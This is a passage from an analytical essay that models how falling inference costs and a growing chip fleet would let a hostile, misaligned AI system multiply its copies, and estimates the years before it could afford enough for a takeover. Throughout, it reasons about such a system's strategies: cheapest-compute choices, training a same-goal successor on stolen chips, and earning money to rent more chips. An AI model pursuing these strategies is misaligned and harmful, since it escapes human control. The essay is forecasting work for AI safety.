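Timing is probably part of the reason. Zhu measured these falls from January 2025, after the steep falls of 2023 and early 2024. Epoch AI's own price record for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond had been nearly flat since May 2024. Zhu also measured price per token without adjusting for how many tokens each task needs, and combined many benchmarks, which makes it harder for a cheap model to qualify by doing well on one of them. The estimate for the top quarter is uncertain because only seven models were above that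 level in January 2025. When Zhu drew 20 plausible capability scores for each model to allow for uncertainty, the annual fall for the top quarter ranged from 1.2-fold to 4.3-fold.

Zhu could not establish whether the cost of a completed task fell or rose. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study. Zhu says that the series cannot test Emberson and Roodman's result, so it is not evidence against a 13-fold fall.

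The studies compare as follows:

| Study | What it prices | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | A token from the cheapest model at a set score | Mostly 2023 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a set score, counting all tokens | 2023 to 2026 | About 13-fold |
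| Zhu, cheapest models | A token from the cheapest model above a set capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6- to 2.3-fold |
| Zhu, whole market | A token at constant capability, averaged over all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

### Which measure fits a count of copies

An index like Zhu's is the right tool for tracking prices across the market. To count copies, we need to know the least compute that can do a worker's job, regardless of what other customers buy. A hostile system trying to multiply has a strong reason to use the method that needs the least compute, so studies that track the cheapest capable model suit the question better, and those that count all the tokens suit it best.

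Those studies assume that the buyer can switch to any new model. Ordinary customers often don't switch, and a misaligned model may be unable to, since a cheaper model from another developer may not share its goals. If it can only copy its own weights, it benefits from better chips and better software for running models, but not from cheaper new models. To keep up with the cheapest-model rate, it would have to train a smaller successor with the same goals. The rate also applies if developers keep producing new models that are misaligned in the same way, because T then covers a type of system rather than one set of weights.

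The 7 per cent annual fall in the prices of existing models probably understates how fast a system that can't change its weights gets cheaper to run, because list prices tend to stay the same even when the cost of running a model drops. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent three weeks after launch. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the cut as passing on savings from running the models more efficiently. A model can therefore get several times cheaper to run without any change to its weights, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

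### Leaked questions and list prices

Benchmark questions and answers often end up on the internet and then in the training data for new models. A model trained on the answers gets a score that overstates its ability. Developers can also train models specifically to score highly on well-known tests, which Emberson and Roodman call "benchmaxxing". Both make a cheap model look as capable as an expensive one, so the cost of a fixed capability appears to fall faster than it does.

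The cheapest-model method is especially vulnerable to models having been trained on the test questions, because at each date it selects the cheapest model that reaches the required score. If some cheap models reach that score only because they were trained on the questions, the method will tend to select them. It will also tend to select cheap models that pass by luck.

Zhu checked for leaked questions by testing whether each benchmark behaved differently for models released in different years. Of the ten benchmarks that linked the capability scale, nine could be tested, and six of those showed the pattern expected from leaks. Models from different years also differ in other ways, so this is not proof. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of the models but changed the estimated gaps in ability between them. It also reduced the estimated annual price fall from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold when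 Zhu took the capability scores at face value, and from 1.7-fold to 1.4-fold under the method Zhu had chosen in advance. The second difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

It is unclear how much leaked test questions distort the cheapest-model rates. Suppose the model that now looks cheapest at a given score reached it only through leaked questions, and the cheapest model with the real ability costs three times as much. If the measured price fell 13-fold a year over three years, the true fall was about 9-fold a year. Because the threefold error is spread over the whole period, only a very large leak could turn a tenfold yearly rate into a threefold one.

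There is also some evidence that leaks can't explain most of the fall. One of Epoch AI's six measures in 2025 was Chatbot Arena, a website where people write their own questions and vote for the better of two answers. Developers can tune a model to please voters, but they can't train it on the answers. Even so, the price of matching GPT-4's original rating there fell from $37.50 to 7 cents in under 19 months.

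All of these studies use list prices, which is another weakness. Large customers negotiate discounts, and providers charge less for work that can wait or for text the model has already processed. The prices people actually pay have fallen faster than the studies show if these discounts have grown since 2025, and more slowly if they have shrunk. Zhu found no public record that shows which happened.

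List prices also include the seller's profit, so a price can fall without any saving in compute. OpenAI attributed its price cuts to efficiency gains, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheaper Chinese models had also put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that a developer which reaches a new level of performance can charge extra until competitors catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that the cost of producing that performance may then be falling more slowly than the price. The shrinking markup would partly explain why costs appear to fall fastest for the newest scores. Gundlach and colleagues attribute only about a threefold fall per year to better models and software, and the rest to chips and competition.

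### How much of the fall belongs to the early years

If the fast rates only reflect the first years of a new market, projecting them forward would be a mistake. Companies first sold access to GPT-4 in 2023, when there was little competition and nobody had put much work into making such models cheap to run. Epoch AI's study mostly covers that period, and its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* dates the price falls to between April 2023 and March 2025.

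The later studies give lower rates, but by differing amounts. Gundlach and colleagues leave out 2023 and still find 5 to 10 times a year up to November 2025. Emberson and Roodman include 2023 and find 13 times a year, though Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that they have only about three years of data and rely on extrapolation for anything earlier. Only Zhu finds that prices had stopped falling, and only for the first seven months of 2026. Monthly price data could easily have missed OpenAI's 80 per cent cut, which came on 30 July, at the end of that period. Prices in this market tend to fall in steps with long gaps between them, so a flat half-year is weak evidence of a lasting change. It is still a reason to doubt that the old rates will continue.

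None of the studies measures the cost of the kind of work a takeover would need, such as jobs that take a person days or weeks. A GPQA Diamond question needs only one short answer. The cost of long jobs could fall faster if models learn to avoid wasted steps, or more slowly if the cheap models that do well on short questions do poorly on long jobs. SWE-bench Verified comes closest to testing this, but it has results for too few models to show which is happening.

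### A low, a central and a high rate

A reasonable central estimate is that the cost of a demanding capability falls tenfold a year. This rate is at the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found and a little below Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold, and both studies counted all the tokens that models use. Leaked questions are a reason to choose a lower rate, but the cost of new and difficult capabilities falls faster, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. A tenfold annual fall halves the cost about every three and a half months.

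A sensible low rate is threefold a year, which halves the cost every seven and a half months. That is between the 4.7-fold pace Emberson and Roodman found for scores two years old and the 2.3-fold fall in the price of Zhu's more capable models. For anyone who thinks the flat months of early 2026 began a lasting slowdown, twofold or less is more sensible.

The high rate is a 30-fold price drop per year, which halves the price every two and a half months. It is close to the 31-fold fall in the top score band on GPQA Diamond and somewhat below Epoch AI's 40-fold rate for GPT-4's score. Emberson and Roodman found a 75-fold rate for newly reached scores, but that is too fast to use over several years because the rate slows as a score gets older. We can leave out the 900-fold rate because it is based on seven months of prices for a single score.

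## Turning a price fall into growth in copies, and how long the growth can last

When the price of a finished task falls tenfold, a customer with a fixed budget can buy ten times as much work, but the world cannot run ten times as many copies. Part of the fall comes from sellers accepting less profit, which does not make chips faster. Another part comes from chips that cost less for the same computing power, which adds copies only when someone buys more chips.

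The price of a task is the product of three numbers:

price = c × h × m

Here c is the compute the task takes, h is what a unit of compute costs the seller, and m is the markup, the price divided by the seller's cost. A copy does a fixed amount of work, so the compute per copy in N = s × C / c falls at the same rate as c. Suppose that in one year the compute per task falls to a third, chips deliver 30 per cent more compute for the same money, and the markup shrinks by a factor of 2.5. The price falls about tenfold (3 × 1.3 × 2.5), but the same chips can run only three times as many copies.

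### Separating the causes

Outsiders can't see the compute or the markup behind a commercial model's price. Gundlach and colleagues worked around this by using open-weight models, which any cloud company can download and sell access to. Competition among these companies should keep the price close to the cost of running the model. If so, a fall in the price of open-weight models at a given score comes mostly from less compute per task and cheaper chips, rather than a smaller markup. Dividing the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in chips gives the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

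The annual factors, for the cheapest models at a given score, are:

| | GPQA Diamond | AIME mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Price fall, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Price fall, open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Part due to cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| What remains: algorithmic efficiency | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The ratio of the first row to the second is roughly the factor by which thinner margins lowered the price, about 1.2 for the science questions and 2.5 for mathematics. The price fell twice as fast for mathematics as for the science questions, but efficiency rose about threefold on both.

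The estimate is less certain than this agreement suggests. Its 90 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond, based on only 35 prices, and from 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME, based on only 30. Epoch AI had tested too few open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified to repeat the calculation for software work.

The correction for chips is also debatable, though it matters little. Gundlach and colleagues took the cost of a given amount of computing power to fall 30 per cent a year, which is a factor of 1.43. The estimate they cite describes a 30 per cent rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3, which would leave a factor of 3.5 or 3.6 for algorithms. A longer comparison suggests that chips improved faster. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 chip, is about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100 of 2016, or roughly 1.5-fold a year, which would leave 3.1 for algorithms.

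The assumption about open-weight prices matters more. When Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues presented an earlier version of the method on LessWrong, a reader doubted that the lowest price always tracks the cost of running a model. The researchers agreed that many providers probably set their prices with fast service in mind. The split also assumes that closed and open models become more efficient at the same pace. If the leading developers have found savings that nobody else has copied, part of the apparent fall in margins is really a gain in efficiency, and c is falling faster than threefold.

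That earlier version removed the effect of chips differently, by comparing old and new models at the prices providers charged in mid-2025, when all of them could run on current hardware. One calculation gave a gain of three- to fourfold a year, and another gave almost twelvefold. Both used prices per token rather than per finished task.

Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues as finding a similar gain, a 3.1-fold rise in energy efficiency on constant hardware. But that gain was spread over 2023 to 2025, so it is less than twofold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, lists two more annual figures close to threefold: an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed to train a model to a set performance halves about every eight months, and Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold a year. The Epoch AI finding is about training, so it can't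 confirm an estimate of what models cost to run.

Threefold a year is a reasonable central estimate of algorithmic efficiency for inference, and anything from twofold to tenfold is possible.

### How the savings arise

The work a chip does for each token grows in proportion to the number of weights in use, so developers save the most computation by getting the same quality from fewer weights. In distillation, they train a small model on the output of a larger one. In a mixture-of-experts model, they divide the weights into groups, and the model uses only a few groups for each token.

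The open model Kimi K2.6, for example, has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token. GPT-5, a model of about the same ability that came out less than a year earlier, probably uses 1.6 to 9 times as many. Shorter reasoning also saves compute.

Better serving software makes the same model cheaper to run. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses at once, so it loads its weights from memory less often. Epoch AI estimates that this multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2. Chunked prefill uses a chip's idle arithmetic units to read the next customer's text while memory speed limits how fast the chip can write the current answer. Each technique gives a provider a one-time gain. Epoch AI thinks most large providers already use speculative decoding, so future gains will have to come from something else.

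### Counting better chips only once

Better chips are easy to count twice in the growth factor g, once in the fall in compute per copy and again in the growth of the fleet. Whether they belong in the calculation depends on the unit used to count the fleet.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its 8-bit operations per second by an H100's. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two, so growth in H100-equivalents already includes hardware progress and should be multiplied only by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If the fleet is measured in dollars, its growth should also be multiplied by the gain in performance per dollar, because a dollar will buy more operations next year than it does today.

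Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock of chips can grow at a different rate from sales, but at present the two rates are close. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, so they sold about 13 million during the year. If they sell 2.5 times that in 2026, they will add 33 million and the stock will grow 2.7-fold, to 53 million.

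Counted in operations, copies multiply by

g = 2.5 × 3 = 7.5

To do the same sum in dollars, divide the 2.5 by the 1.3-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar. Spending on chips must be growing about 1.9-fold a year, and so

g = 1.9 × 1.3 × 3 = 7.5

Growth in operations already includes the gain in chips, so multiplying by that gain again overstates the yearly growth in copies as 9.8-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Multiplying the 2.5-fold growth in operations by the whole tenfold price fall gives 25, which is worse because it also treats thinner margins as extra capacity. After three years, the 25-fold rate overstates the number of copies by a factor of 37, since 7.5³ is about 420 and 25³ is about 15,600. If a hostile system needed 100 times its present copies, it would need 2.3 years at the correct 7.5-fold rate and 1.4 years at the 25-fold rate.

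H100-equivalents probably understate the growth in the number of agents. Agents with long contexts depend mostly on memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data, and the fleet's bandwidth is growing faster than its arithmetic (4.1-fold a year against 3.4-fold in Epoch AI's model of inference). In *Data Insights*, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold. Using 4.6 instead of 2.5 in the formula would give a g of about 14. But that may count gains from better serving software twice, because a measure of the work chips actually deliver can include them and the threefold estimate of algorithmic efficiency already does. Using 2.5 is more cautious.

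All of this assumes that the hostile system keeps a constant share of the fleet. Other assumptions give different growth factors:

| What the hostile system controls | Yearly growth in its compute | g |
|---|---|---|
| A constant share of the world's fleet | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| The whole fleet of a developer growing as fast as OpenAI | 4 | 12 |
| A fixed budget, if rents fall as fast as chips improve | 1.3 | 4 |
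| A fixed set of stolen chips | 1 | 3 |

Every row also assumes the system can move to more efficient models that share its goals. If it can only copy its own weights, g is a little above 2.5 when its share of the fleet stays constant.

### Why cheaper training is a different measure

Some estimates of algorithmic progress are much larger. The best known comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to train a model to reach a given score falls 16- to 60-fold a year. The estimate does not cover the compute needed to run a model.

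For each of several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the post finds the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median fall in training compute across the levels is 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels the author trusted most is 57-fold, which the post rounds to 60. Single levels range from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so the method is sensitive to individual models. The author's overall judgement is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

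"Catch-up" in the title means that the post measures how fast other developers can repeat what a leading model has already done. This is easier than leading because followers can train on the output of existing models and already know the result is possible.

One reader argued that the high rates came from two models known for using a lot of compute, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3. The author removed both, which left the median at 16 and lowered the average to 44, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers tune later models to the benchmarks. But the reader agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up and forecast a fall of about thirteenfold over the following year.

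The newer models in the data also tend to be reasoning models, tested at their highest effort. They reach a given score with less training and more inference, which improves the MIRI measure but reduces the number of copies. In the post's example, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. But it was more expensive to use, because it cost about as much per token and wrote many more tokens per answer.

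The MIRI rate does affect who can train a dangerous model. MIRI cites an estimate that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A thousand H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need 110 days to do that many. If the requirement falls 20-fold in a year, they would need five or six days. A hostile system could then use a modest number of stolen chips to train a smaller successor with its own goals. The number of copies it could run would still depend on the successor's inference costs, which the evidence suggests are falling about threefold a year.

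### How long the fleet can keep growing

Growth in the fleet has already slowed. Epoch AI finds that quarterly chip sales, measured in computing power, grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for hardware, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but these could be chance or a lull before the next generation of chips.

Money is the most likely limit on this growth. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70 per cent a year. If total spending grew at that pace, it would reach nearly $5 trillion in 2029, and it is hard to see who would pay for that unless AI had made the economy grow much faster.

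The fleet would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. Suppose buyers add 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and spend the same amount annually in later years, while chips keep delivering 30 per cent more computing power per dollar each year. Buyers would add 43 million in 2027 and 56 million in 2028. Ignoring chips that wear out, the fleet would grow 1.8-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028.

A single developer's compute can grow faster than the world's total only for a while. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading companies start with a fifth of the world's compute between them and grow fourfold a year while the world's total triples each year. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. So the g of 12 in the table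 could last a few years at most.

Chips will eventually reach a physical limit on how many operations they can do with a given amount of energy. That would slow growth in the number of copies but need not end it, because better chips account for a factor of only 1.3 in the 2.5-fold yearly growth. If chips stopped improving and spending kept rising at the same rate, the fleet would still grow 1.9-fold a year. Even if chips had only a tenfold improvement in performance per dollar left, gains of 30 to 50 per cent a year would take six to nine years to use it up.

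### How small a capable model can get

Software has no comparably clear limit. Epoch AI points out that writing a token must take at least about one operation. GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion, so that minimum is eleven orders of magnitude lower, too far away to help predict the next few years.

A nearer limit comes from how developers reduce the compute needed for inference. They can do this by using more compute in training, but only over a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimated that ten times the training compute cuts inference compute about tenfold at the same performance. If all of the threefold yearly gain came from this exchange, and two or three orders of magnitude were left, developers would exhaust it in four to six years.

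There may also be a minimum size for a model that can do general work. A copy that replaces a person has to plan, use tools, notice its own mistakes and know enough about the world to cope with the unexpected. A model stores its knowledge in its weights, and one that is too small may not have room for everything it needs. Nobody knows the minimum. If the whole threefold yearly gain came from using fewer weights, a model as good as Kimi K2.6 would need about 1 billion weights per token after three years instead of 32 billion.

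The evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the best score that a fixed budget could buy. On GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of stored knowledge, that score had levelled off by late 2025. On competition mathematics it rose quickly, and a model that cost ten cents to run through the test matched the score of a one-dollar model from about three months earlier. They suggest that developers had improved mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own successes and failures and does not make it more expensive to run. Plausibly, skills compress well and knowledge compresses badly, though two or three benchmarks are too few to establish this. Gundlach and colleagues also suspect that each group of weights in a mixture-of-experts model needs to be a certain size to be useful.

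Very small models sometimes match very large ones on tests. In July 2024, Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, became the first model in MIRI's data to score above 25 on the index. A year later EXAONE 4.0, with 1.2 billion weights, did too. The reader who had disputed the MIRI result had no explanation for this model. Few people would expect it to replace Llama 3.1 across the full range of work, and its score shows how much a test result can overstate general ability.

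The main worry here is distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. They are likely to do best on tasks like those they saw in training, and worse on unfamiliar ones. That matters little to a company with a narrow, repetitive job, but a takeover would involve unfamiliar problems and opponents trying to create them. If a tenth of a copy's work, measured by cost, still needs the large model, the copy can never become more than ten times cheaper, even if the small model does the rest for free. If distillation cut costs threefold a year, it would reach that limit in about two years. Further savings would have to come from making the large model cheaper to run.

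### Automated research

AI systems that do AI research could push the rate up. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a loop in which these systems improve AI software, which makes them better researchers, so progress speeds up without new chips. Forethought argues that if the loop is strong enough, hardware constraints become irrelevant to how quickly AI becomes extremely powerful. The scarcity argument would then fail almost at once, because existing chips could run rapidly growing numbers of copies.

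The main objection is that research needs compute as well. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, reviews past advances and reports some small tests. It found that the largest improvements had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply find them at small scale and then scale them up. If so, automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which would use chips that could otherwise run copies. But the finding is about advances in capability, and some savings in inference, such as faster serving software, may take less compute to test.

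Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better training data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress, and that relaxing some doubtful statistical assumptions could change existing estimates by almost a factor of ten. It is unclear whether automated researchers would speed up work on data as much as work on algorithms.

Even a large acceleration in efficiency gains would shorten the wait less than proportionally. If automated research raised the yearly gain from threefold to tenfold, g would rise from 7.5 to 25, and the time to close a hundredfold gap would fall from 2.3 years to 1.4.

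### Growth factors for the estimate

| | Algorithmic efficiency | Fleet growth | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Central | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| High | 10 | 3 | 30 |

The low case applies if chip spending levels off and the cheapest models prove too brittle for general work. The high case requires the fleet to keep tripling, as it did in 2025, and software to improve much faster than the MIT data show, either because automated research speeds it up or because those data miss some of the leading developers' savings.

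The central rate, a g of 7.5, looks reasonable for two or three years. It would multiply the possible number of copies by about 56 after two years and 420 after three. After that, spending on chips and the search for smaller models both look likely to run into limits, and a g nearer 4 is a better guess. A system that needs fifty times its starting number of copies would reach that number before the slowdown begins. One that needs a thousand times as many would take 4.1 years if g drops to 4 after the second year, compared with 3.4 years if g stays at 7.5.

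## Choosing the starting date: why the newest capability costs most to run

The central count of 100 million copies is for models at about GPT-5's level. If GPT-5's abilities were enough for a takeover attempt, the years of protection would have started when OpenAI released the model in August 2025. Most people who worry about takeover have a more capable system in mind. For that system, the years of protection start on the day it first works, when a copy will probably need more compute than at any later time.

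METR's (2026) review of ways to measure agents' ability gives a more exact way to put this. The cost of a score is the fewest dollars a user must spend on a task for an agent to reach that score, and it is infinite if no amount of spending is enough. A capability's starting date is when this cost first becomes finite for some model.

### Rising costs at the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model of the day on their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the cost of reaching any given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Both can happen at once because a higher score can take much more inference. For example, if inference gets ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the cost of setting a new record rises tenfold. The 3-to-18 range is rough, because their sample has only five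 to seven record-setting results for each benchmark.

Higher spending was associated with roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond. It mattered much less on the software and mathematics tests, where record scores rose 12 to 14 per cent faster than scores adjusted for cost.

### When a capability first exists

The starting date can be earlier than ordinary tests show. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested six models from three generations on software, mathematics and medicine tasks. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget, and also included earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. With large budgets, the newer models solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, so a test with a small budget can miss much of what a new model can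 do. A dangerous capability could therefore be available to anyone willing to pay for it some time before evaluators notice.

Money can't always bring the date forward, though. METR (2026) set agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,400, for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents each spent over $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains vanished when METR reran the final programs. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. On this task, the newer models made progress that the older ones didn't make at any level of spending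 tried. METR did not test models released after Opus 4.8, which may do considerably better.

Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most of these runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, but any copy that does research needs compute for its experiments as well as for its own thinking. If experiments are 80 per cent of the cost, making the model's thinking ten times cheaper saves only 18 per cent of the total.

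### Gains that cost money at every use

Toby Ord expects new capabilities to be expensive to run at first, partly because he finds that recent improvements came mostly from longer reasoning. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model that Ord assumed it was built from. The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard mathematics questions. About 6 of those points came from better answers at the same length, and the other 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times longer. Longer reasoning accounted for 82 per cent of the gain on those questions, 63 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 92 per cent on competition mathematics. These figures come from one pair of models, and Ord notes that outsiders lack the data to repeat the comparison between later generations.

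Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers have little room left to improve models through more reinforcement learning instead of longer reasoning. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models, a hundredfold increase in inference raised a mathematics score from about 20 to 80 per cent. He estimates that the same gain from reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute for that training. Such increases were affordable while developers used very little compute for reinforcement learning. By his estimate, they had increased it about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training, but any further increase would raise the total cost almost in proportion. He therefore expects most future gains of this kind to need longer reasoning, which users pay for every time they run the model.

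Ord calculates in his Forethought essay that if a new model gets its ability from a hundredfold increase in inference per task, the same chips can work on only 1 per cent as many tasks at once. A cluster that could have run a million copies of a model improved through training alone could run only 10,000 copies of this one. A thief would also gain less from stealing the weights, since running the model would still take all that compute.

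The number of copies falls to 1 per cent only if every task needs the extra inference. Ord points out that users can adjust the amount, using a lot for a hard problem and very little for an easy one. Suppose a copy needs a hundred times the usual inference for a tenth of its work and the usual amount for the rest. It then uses about 11 times the usual amount on average, and the chips can run 9 per cent as many copies instead of 1 per cent.

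### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026 Epoch AI replied that these costs are real but may not last. It gave the example of the first AI that can perfectly reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. If the cost fell tenfold each year, the fastest rate Epoch AI thinks likely, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

It also gave a measured case from the FrontierMath benchmark. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27 per cent of the problems right. In December GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. At that rate the cost would fall fivefold in a year, which is at the slow end of Epoch AI's range of 5 to 10, and the $50,000 job would still cost $2,000 after two years.

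Epoch AI also thinks the evidence on reinforcement learning is too thin to support the 10,000-fold figure. Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, although he found a version of one chart that confirms the relative scale. The stronger objection is that methods improve. In one study, a newer reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's. If developers have made similar progress, new capabilities will need less extra reasoning when they arrive.

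The two positions are mostly compatible for counting copies. Ord gives good reasons to expect N₀, the number of copies at the start, to be low for a new capability, while Epoch AI mainly addresses how fast the cost falls afterwards. Only their dispute over reinforcement learning affects the estimate of N₀.

### The first price compared with a person's wage

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has pointed out that the first price also matters relative to what a person would charge for the same work. If an AI costs less to run than a person would charge, it can earn more than it costs, and its owner can use the profit to rent chips for more copies. A hostile system that costs more than it earns could not grow in this way.

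Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, looked for a trend in METR's data. METR describes a model by its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that it completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of such a task by its length to get an hourly cost, which he could compare with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer. He read the costs from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon lengthens as it uses more compute:

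| Model | Length of task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | At its cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Near its limit | $13 |
| GPT-5 | About 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | At its cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours, its limit | $350 |

Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, even at their cheapest points. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, models would be able to do longer tasks some time before it became affordable to use them for those tasks.

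David Rein of METR was less concerned about cost in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview recorded in September 2025. METR was then allowing its agents about 8 million tokens per task. For the longer tasks, he thought this cost at most a tenth of what an expert would charge, though he did not have exact figures. But he expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to make better use of extra compute.

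Neither account settles whether AI is getting more expensive relative to people. Ord's chart covers a handful of models, none newer than GPT-5, and he did not plot their costs against their release dates. METR only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, and Ord suspects the true costs may be several times lower, which would put o3 near or below the human wage. Epoch AI adds that every model he considered was among the best at its release, so the data can't be used to measure how quickly the same ability gets cheaper. In these figures, no model cost anything like a hundred times as much as a person, even at its limit. If a dangerous capability arrived at a similar price, its copies would be scarce because the hostile system had few chips, and the price would do little to stop other users from running them.

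### A hundredfold shortfall at three rates

In the invented case from earlier, the hostile system can run 5,000 copies on the day the capability appears but needs 500,000. Each copy then uses 100 times as much compute as the system could give it if all 500,000 were running.

The shortfall shrinks by the growth factor g each year. At the low, central and high values of g, the compute each copy needs exceeds what the system can spare by these factors:

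| Time since the capability appeared | g = 4 | g = 7.5 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One year | 25 | 13 | 3.3 |
| Two years | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Three years | 1.6 | 0.2 | under 0.01 |
| Shortfall ends after | 3.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |

If the new capability needs ten times more reasoning than this, the wait is 1.1 years longer at the central rate. Starting the count late matters about as much. If evaluators test with small budgets and notice the capability a year after it first became possible, they may believe they have 2.3 years at the central rate when only 1.3 remain. At the high rate, only about four months would remain.

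### When the capability arrives late

All this assumes that chips are scarce when the capability appears. If it appears later, the fleet may already be large enough to run a dangerous number of copies. Suppose the capability in the example arrives three years later than expected, and each year the fleet grows 2.5-fold and the compute needed per copy falls threefold. The hostile system could then run about 2.1 million copies on the first day, four times what it needs, and T would be zero.

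The result depends on whether three years of efficiency gains carry over to a capability that nobody has built yet. Faster serving software would probably help any new model. Shorter reasoning might not carry over, because developers usually have to get a model to do a job at all before they can train it to do so concisely. If none of the gains carried over and only the fleet grew, the system would start with 78,000 copies and reach 500,000 in about 11 months.

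How scarce copies are at first also depends on why the capability was late. If researchers lacked a training method, the chips and software would already be in place when they found one, and the first models could be cheap to run. Ord says earlier trends in training would have led us to expect this, with the first human-level systems costing much less than human labour. But if the capability needed enormous amounts of inference that nobody could yet afford, it would appear as soon as someone could pay for a few copies, and copies would be scarce at first whatever the year. Someone who expects dangerous AI to take a long time because researchers still lack the right ideas should therefore expect less protection from scarce compute when it comes.

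A developer could also get through the expensive period before outsiders see the model. In his Forethought essay, Ord describes a method called iterated distillation and amplification. The developer gives a model a lot of inference to improve its performance, trains a new model to produce the same answers without the extra inference, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its final version was rated 5,185 when it searched ahead through possible moves, far above the best human players. Without search it was still rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

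Ord is unsure whether this would work for language models. If it did, only the company would have the expensive version of a dangerous capability, and the first version anyone else saw might already be cheap enough to run in large numbers. The years of protection would have begun with the expensive version, so some or all of them could have passed before the release.

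## Allowing for rising demand

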